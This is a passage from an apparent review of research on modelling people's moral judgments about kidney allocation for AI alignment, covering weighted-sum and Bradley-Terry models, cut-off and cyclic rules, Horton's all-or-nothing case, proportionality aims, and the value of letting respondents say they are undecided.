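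Adding a retest to the experiment on lower ranks described earlier would show whether people change their minds about two patients more often when they rank both below a third patient than when they compare only those two.

| Result for pairs | What it suggests for rankings of several people | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People waver over close calls | Neighbours should swap places more often than patients who are far apart | Repeated pairs only |
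| Some people's weights drift | Repeat some rankings on another day before using them for decisions | Repeated pairs only |
| Forced choices hide a wish for equal treatment | Let respondents tie patients or ask for a lottery | Pairs of groups in the car experiments; physicians have tied treatments, not patients |
| Undecided people still lean one way | Don't assume that tied patients would come in random order if ties weren't allowed | One small experiment with pairs |
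| Active questioning can miss a change of mind | Choose some of the sets of patients at random | Simulated pairs only |

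## 2015 to 2026: moral judgments that follow rules or change with the options offered

Even a respondent who answers consistently may decide in a way that no weighted sum of features can reproduce. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews in which 20 members of the American public talked through their choices between kidney patients. Half used a cut-off or treated some feature in another non-linear way. Three considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, and one explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. Four gave weight to waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, which the interviewers had told them was the average life expectancy on dialysis.

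A weighted sum adds as much for a third dependant as for the first. Researchers can correct this by recording only whether a patient has dependants. Each patient still has a fixed score, regardless of who else needs the kidney, but other rules from the interviews make a fixed score impossible.

| What interviewees did | Can each patient have a fixed score? |
|---|---|
| Counted dependants as yes or no | Yes, after recoding |
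| Ignored waits of less than about five years | Yes, after recoding |
| Counted child dependants only if the patient was young | Yes, if the model combines the two features |
| Ignored small differences between patients | No |
| Looked at dependants only if the years of life gained were close | No |
| Gave waiting more weight when the patients were otherwise alike | No |

When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighting the features and adding them up came closest to their own method, although they could say only which weights were larger. The interviews therefore don't show that people reject weighted sums. In hard cases, eight of the 20 participants named a single deciding feature, and four gave each patient points.

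### Adding a third patient

Take three patients of the same age:

| Patient | Dependants | Years waiting | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| E | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| F | 3 | 1 | 10 |

One respondent gives two points for having any dependants and half a point for each year waiting, and ignores the years of life gained. D then has 3.5 points, E has 3 and F has 2.5.

A weighted sum of dependants and years waiting can match this respondent's choice of D over E only if D's one dependant counts for more than the three extra years E has waited. With four points per dependant and one per year, D scores 7 and E scores 6, but F scores 13. The model therefore ranks F first, whereas the respondent would rank F last. Any other positive weights that favour D over E also rank F first.

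The full ranking D, E, F would reveal the error, because no positive weights fit it, but the single question "E or F?" would also reveal it. If the survey includes enough different numbers of dependants, the researcher can recode the feature without using longer lists. Cut-offs also occur outside moral choices. A car buyer may care whether five people fit but not how much room is left over. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) draws on general research about how people simplify, rescale or drop features before they compare options.

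Another interviewee put years of life gained first and considered dependants only if the patients' gains were close. If "close" means less than five years apart, F beats D, because their gains differ by four years and F has more dependants. D beats E for the same reason. But E beats F, because E would gain eight more years. The respondent follows one rule without error, yet the answers form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them.

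With all three patients competing for one kidney, this respondent might first drop F, whose gain is far below E's, and then choose D over E. If E withdrew, the same rule would pick F over D. A ranking would not show this cycle, so a survey would need both pair and three-way questions to find it. A shopper who ignores price differences under £20 could have circular preferences for the same reason.

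Strict lexical priority, in which one feature always comes first and another only breaks ties, causes less trouble. For example, a rule might always favour the patient who has waited longest and break ties by number of dependants. If waiting is counted in whole years and nobody has more than four dependants, five points per year and one per dependant always give the right order. The probabilities are harder to get right. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those weights imply odds of 148 to one when patients differ only by one year of waiting, but 2.7 to one when they differ only by one dependant, even though the respondent may follow both parts of the rule equally strictly.

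### How much accuracy the rules add

A model can learn cut-offs and combinations of features from a person's answers. The model by Cousins and colleagues first converts features into points, using a separate curve for each feature. The curve may rise in a sudden step and may depend on one other feature. The model then adds up each patient's points and compares the totals, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

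They tested it on the answers of 55 people from Boerstler and colleagues' two kidney studies, and on five simulated people who followed rules like those from the interviews. Each model learned from 70% of a person's answers and predicted the rest.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated rule-followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Model with learned curves | 90% | 90% | 89% |
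| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |

For real people, the learned curves are at most one percentage point more accurate than the weighted sum. This doesn't prove that people use weighted sums, because accuracy is a poor test of how someone decides. The gain was also small for a simulated person who did follow a rule. This person gave a point to any patient with dependants, a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, and a point to whichever patient would gain more life, with some random error. The weighted sum predicted 74% of this person's choices and the learned curves 76%.

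The models again differed by two points for one real participant (78% against 76%). The curves suggested that this person cared much more about the first dependant than the second, and considered years of life gained only for patients without dependants. This account is plausible, but Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their model's explanations still need testing with users.

The model still gives every patient a separate total, so it can't represent rules that depend on how close two patients are. It doesn't quite fit even the simulated person above. For example, three patients might gain 18, 14 and 10 years of life and get 0, 1 and 2 points from the other two rules. The first ties with the second, and the second ties with the third, so fixed scores would predict an even split between the first and third. But the third beats the first by a point and, with the simulated error, wins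 84% of the time.

Cousins and colleagues extend their model from pairs to larger sets by assuming Luce's choice axiom, under which adding a third patient can't change the odds of choosing the first over the second. Their curves therefore improve the description of each patient but don't account for the effect of the other options.

### Trade-offs people refuse

In a weighted sum, enough of one feature can make up for any shortage of another. Some moral views are incompatible with this. For example, many people would say that a hospital must not move a patient up the waiting list in return for a donation, however large.

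In *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) reviewed 277 studies of moral decisions, choice models and machine learning. They conclude that standard choice models leave out moral costs and benefits, and they cite a 2015 paper by Chorus for the view that moral decisions conflict with the models' assumptions. For instance, treating one patient may lower the total benefit but respect that patient's right to care.

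Their criticism applies to surveys that describe only the outcomes of a choice. A weighted sum can include a rule as a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a patient has paid for priority, with a penalty large enough to outweigh everything else. But if a respondent never breaks the rule, the best-fitting penalty is infinite. The survey must also include patients who have paid, or the answers won't show whether a respondent objects to payment or doesn't care about it.

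Smeele and colleagues recommend using machine learning to find better forms for these models. The kidney results above, however, suggest that flexible models may need more answers than most respondents will give. The neural network beat the weighted sum for the simulated people, who gave 1,000 answers each, but did slightly worse for the real people, who gave a few hundred.

Asking people to rank more options doesn't reveal a refusal either, because some option always comes first, even if the respondent finds them all unacceptable. Respondents could draw a line across their ranking to separate the acceptable options from the rest. This would also be useful for products, since someone with a peanut allergy won't accept peanuts at any discount. But people usually expect others to follow the same rule only when their refusal is moral.

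### One child or two

Whether an act is acceptable can also depend on what else the person could have done. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) discusses a case that the philosopher Joe Horton published in 2017. Two children face a deadly threat, and you can do nothing, save one by sacrificing your arms, or save both by sacrificing your arms.

Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one child seems wrong, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. But if you could reach only one child, saving that child would surely be permissible, and admirable too.

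| Situation | Save nobody | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can reach only one child | Permissible | Permissible | Impossible |
| You can reach both | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |

Suppose an act is permissible if its score reaches a certain level. When you can reach both children, saving nobody must score at least that level and saving one must score below it. Saving nobody must therefore score higher than saving one, which implies that letting both children die is better than saving one. Using a different level in each situation doesn't help, because the second row alone requires this order.

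What people would choose is easier to model than what they would call permissible. Suppose 60% of people would give up their arms to save one child rather than nobody, and the same people would do so to save two. When all three options are available, 40% save nobody, none save just one child, and 60% save both. Luce's rule, fitted to the two comparisons with saving nobody, gives saving one and saving both equal weights, so it predicts that 25% would save nobody, 37.5% would save one, and 37.5% would save both.

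This resembles the problem with the two buses, and a nested model can solve it. In that model, people first decide whether to make the sacrifice and then how many children to save. Shoppers show the same pattern, since hardly anyone takes only one pair of socks when two pairs cost no more. But a shopper who takes one pair wrongs nobody, unlike someone who saves fewer children than they could for the same sacrifice.

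Kidney donation is a more realistic version. A living donor who owes nobody a kidney might be able to give one directly to a patient, or start a chain of swaps that saves two. The donor undergoes the same operation either way. If we ask only whether the donor should give a kidney to that one patient, we miss why the answer changes when a chain is possible.

Wiegmann and Meyer in 2015, and Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer in 2020, reported that adding options shifted people's judgments about trolley problems. These shifts don't by themselves show that people reason as in Horton's case. One way to check would be to add an option plainly worse than all the others, such as killing more people for no benefit. Such an option gives people no reason to think differently about the original acts, so a shift would look more like the context effects found in ordinary choices.

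### Better acts and permissible acts

Horton's verdicts become paradoxical only when combined with another principle he proposed, that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, we ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one. The principle works in everyday cases. For example, if you aren't going to say something nice, you should say nothing rather than something nasty.

*All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* presents another case in response. One button saves a hundred children, and a second saves the same hundred and also stops another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button drops you into burning coals to die in agony. Doing nothing seems permissible, and pressing the first button seems wrong, because it needlessly lets a child lose a foot. Horton's principle implies that someone who won't press the second button ought to do nothing and let the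 hundred children die.

The paper traces this absurd conclusion to the principle. A wrong act can be morally better than a permissible one, so if you aren't going to save both children in Horton's case, you are still permitted to save one. Horton's own solution is that anyone willing to lose their arms for one child must save both. The paper objects that, on this view, if two people both did nothing, only the one who had been willing to help would have acted wrongly.

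If we distinguish better from permissible, a fixed score can still be used, but only to rank acts from better to worse. Saving both children is better than saving one, and saving one is better than saving nobody, whichever of these acts are available. Permissibility needs a second calculation, because an act is wrong if another available act is morally better and the agent has no good enough excuse for not doing it. When you can save both, saving only one is wrong because saving the other requires no further sacrifice, but saving nobody is still permissible because losing your arms is a good enough excuse.

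Surveys should therefore ask separately which act is better and which acts are acceptable, and shouldn't combine the answers. A ranking from best to worst would answer only the first question. Kidney surveys usually ask who *should* get the kidney, which is a problem because some respondents may name the better outcome while others reject whatever they consider wrong.

Another reply is to redescribe the options. Saving one child while needlessly leaving another to die is arguably a different act from saving the only child you can reach. If every description mentions the options the person rejected, the same act never appears in two different sets, so no answers can violate IIA.

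This reply reduces predictive power, because answers about one set can no longer be used to predict answers about another. Three acts can form four different sets of two or more, and describing each act separately in each set gives nine descriptions to score. Ten acts give 5,110. A researcher could instead add a single feature, the number of children left behind needlessly, and estimate one weight for it. That model could predict new cases only if the researcher has guessed correctly which missed opportunity matters. Redescription also reduces predictive power when researchers use it to explain consumer choices.

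### When the pattern matters

Some moral aims concern a whole series of decisions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) includes among these proportionality (each group should get its share) and equal treatment (cases that differ only in a characteristic such as gender should have the same result). Someone with these aims may have no view about who should get the next kidney until they know who will get the others.

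Flanigan and Si's simplest example, adapted here to kidneys, has two equally good kidneys and two districts, North and South. A respondent wants only for each district to get a kidney. If the second kidney is going South, the first should go North, and vice versa. When a survey asks about the first kidney alone, these reasons cancel out, and the respondent has no reason to prefer either district. They prove that in such cases even unlimited answers to single comparisons can't reveal how much a person cares about the aim.

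Suppose this aim has 90% of the weight in the respondent's judgment, and helping North, where the respondent's family lives, has the other 10%. Only the family aim affects the answers, so a model trained on them learns to send both kidneys North. On the respondent's own scale from 0 to 1, that policy scores 0.10, while giving each district one kidney scores 0.95.

An aim can also leave a trace that the model misreads. Suppose someone wants North to get 55% of the kidneys and South 45%, and measures how bad a policy is by the squared distances from these targets:

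| Policy | Distance from the targets |
|---|---|
| One kidney each | 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 |
| Both to North | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |
| Both to South | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

Sending the first kidney North improves the result by 0.60 if the second goes South, and worsens it by 0.40 if the second goes North. If the respondent averages these two possibilities, sending the first kidney North improves the result by 0.10. The same is true of the second kidney. In the model, the respondent therefore sends both kidneys North, so North receives 100% of them instead of the target of 55%.

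Equal treatment is easier to protect. If two patients differ only in gender, a scoring function that leaves gender out will give them the same score. Other features related to gender could still reintroduce the difference, so researchers would need to check the decisions as well as the list of features. But researchers can't tell from a single comparison whether a respondent cares about equal treatment, because either answer is consistent with equal treatment if the respondent decides the matching case the same way.

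The proof that an aim can vanish completely assumes that respondents treat every possible set of other decisions alike, but real respondents probably have some idea of what usually happens. Someone who believes that hospitals neglect the old may choose an older patient to redress the balance. That answer contains information about proportionality, but it mixes the person's aim with a belief that may be false. Telling respondents which patients received the last ten kidneys would help separate the two.

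This problem also arises outside morality. A family that wants variety can't say whether to have pasta on Tuesday until it knows what it's having on Monday. Flanigan and Si point out that research on electing committees has long recognised the same difficulty, since a voter's opinion of one candidate may depend on who else wins a seat.

Ranking whole policies would solve this problem. In the first example, the respondent would put the two policies that give each district one kidney above the two that don't. According to *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Johnston and others have asked people to compare allocation policies in pairs. Ranking more patients for one kidney wouldn't help, because the respondent still wouldn't know about the other kidneys.

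Ten kidneys can be divided between two districts in only eleven ways. If the policy also depends on age, dependants and waiting time, there are far too many possible policies to list. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities directly and using those priorities to interpret their comparisons, but leave the full development of this method to future work.

### What "I can't decide" adds

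Priorities can also conflict within a single case. A standard model keeps only the difference between the total strength of the reasons for one patient and that for the other. Flanigan and Si add up the reasons for each patient separately, so their model can distinguish a person with no strong reasons for either patient from one with strong reasons for both.

Suppose dependants and waiting time each have half the weight, and the differences between patients run from 0 to 1. In this example, a person is indifferent if the reasons on both sides add up to less than 0.4. Otherwise, the person is conflicted if the difference between the two sides is less than 40% of their total.

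| First patient's lead on dependants | Second patient's lead on waiting | Reasons for each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.40 and 0.35 | Conflict |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 and 0.05 | Indifference |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.40 and 0.05 | Chooses the first patient |

The difference is 0.05 in both of the top rows, so the Bradley-Terry model would predict the same nearly even split for each.

There is some evidence that people are often undecided in this way. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews for signs such as hedging, self-correction and discomfort with choosing. Eighteen interviews contained at least one sign, and eight contained signs in two or more of the three comparisons. These signs show hesitation, but not whether it came from conflict or from indifference.

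They then simulated 40 people with different weights on five features, chose the questions by active learning, and measured the total error in the estimated weights, which can range from 0 to 2. With the thresholds used in the table, the results after 100 questions were:

| How the survey handled indecision | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| People had to choose, and did so as the Bradley-Terry model predicts | 0.16 |
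| People could say they were undecided, but the model ignored those answers | 0.34 |
| The model learned from those answers | 0.014 |

When the model used reports of indecision, its error fell below 0.05 after only about 25 questions. Reports of conflict narrow down the weights much more than choices do, because they show that the two sides are nearly balanced and not just which side has the stronger reasons. A single "undecided" option worked almost as well as separate options for conflict and indifference.

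The saving would probably be smaller with real people. The simulated people made random errors when choosing between patients but never when recognising that they were indifferent, so every answer contained some completely reliable information about their weights. Flanigan and Si warn that real respondents may say they are undecided to avoid the effort of choosing, and that the gains may shrink without active learning.

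Forcing a choice can also distort the weights if undecided people don't behave as the model assumes. In another simulation, they tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured the patient most like themselves. The resulting errors in the weights were 14% to 24% of the maximum. On average, the decisions lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake, but favouring similar patients led to a loss of 39% in the worst possible case.

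Indecision also occurs outside moral choices. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that difficult trade-offs can lead people to put off choosing. A longer list gives respondents more chances to feel torn, and a ranking without ties doesn't show when they do. Allowing ties would help the model estimate the weights, but a hospital would still need to know what a tie means. A lottery may suit two patients whose claims seem equal, but a respondent torn between strong claims may first want to discuss the case or learn more about the patients.
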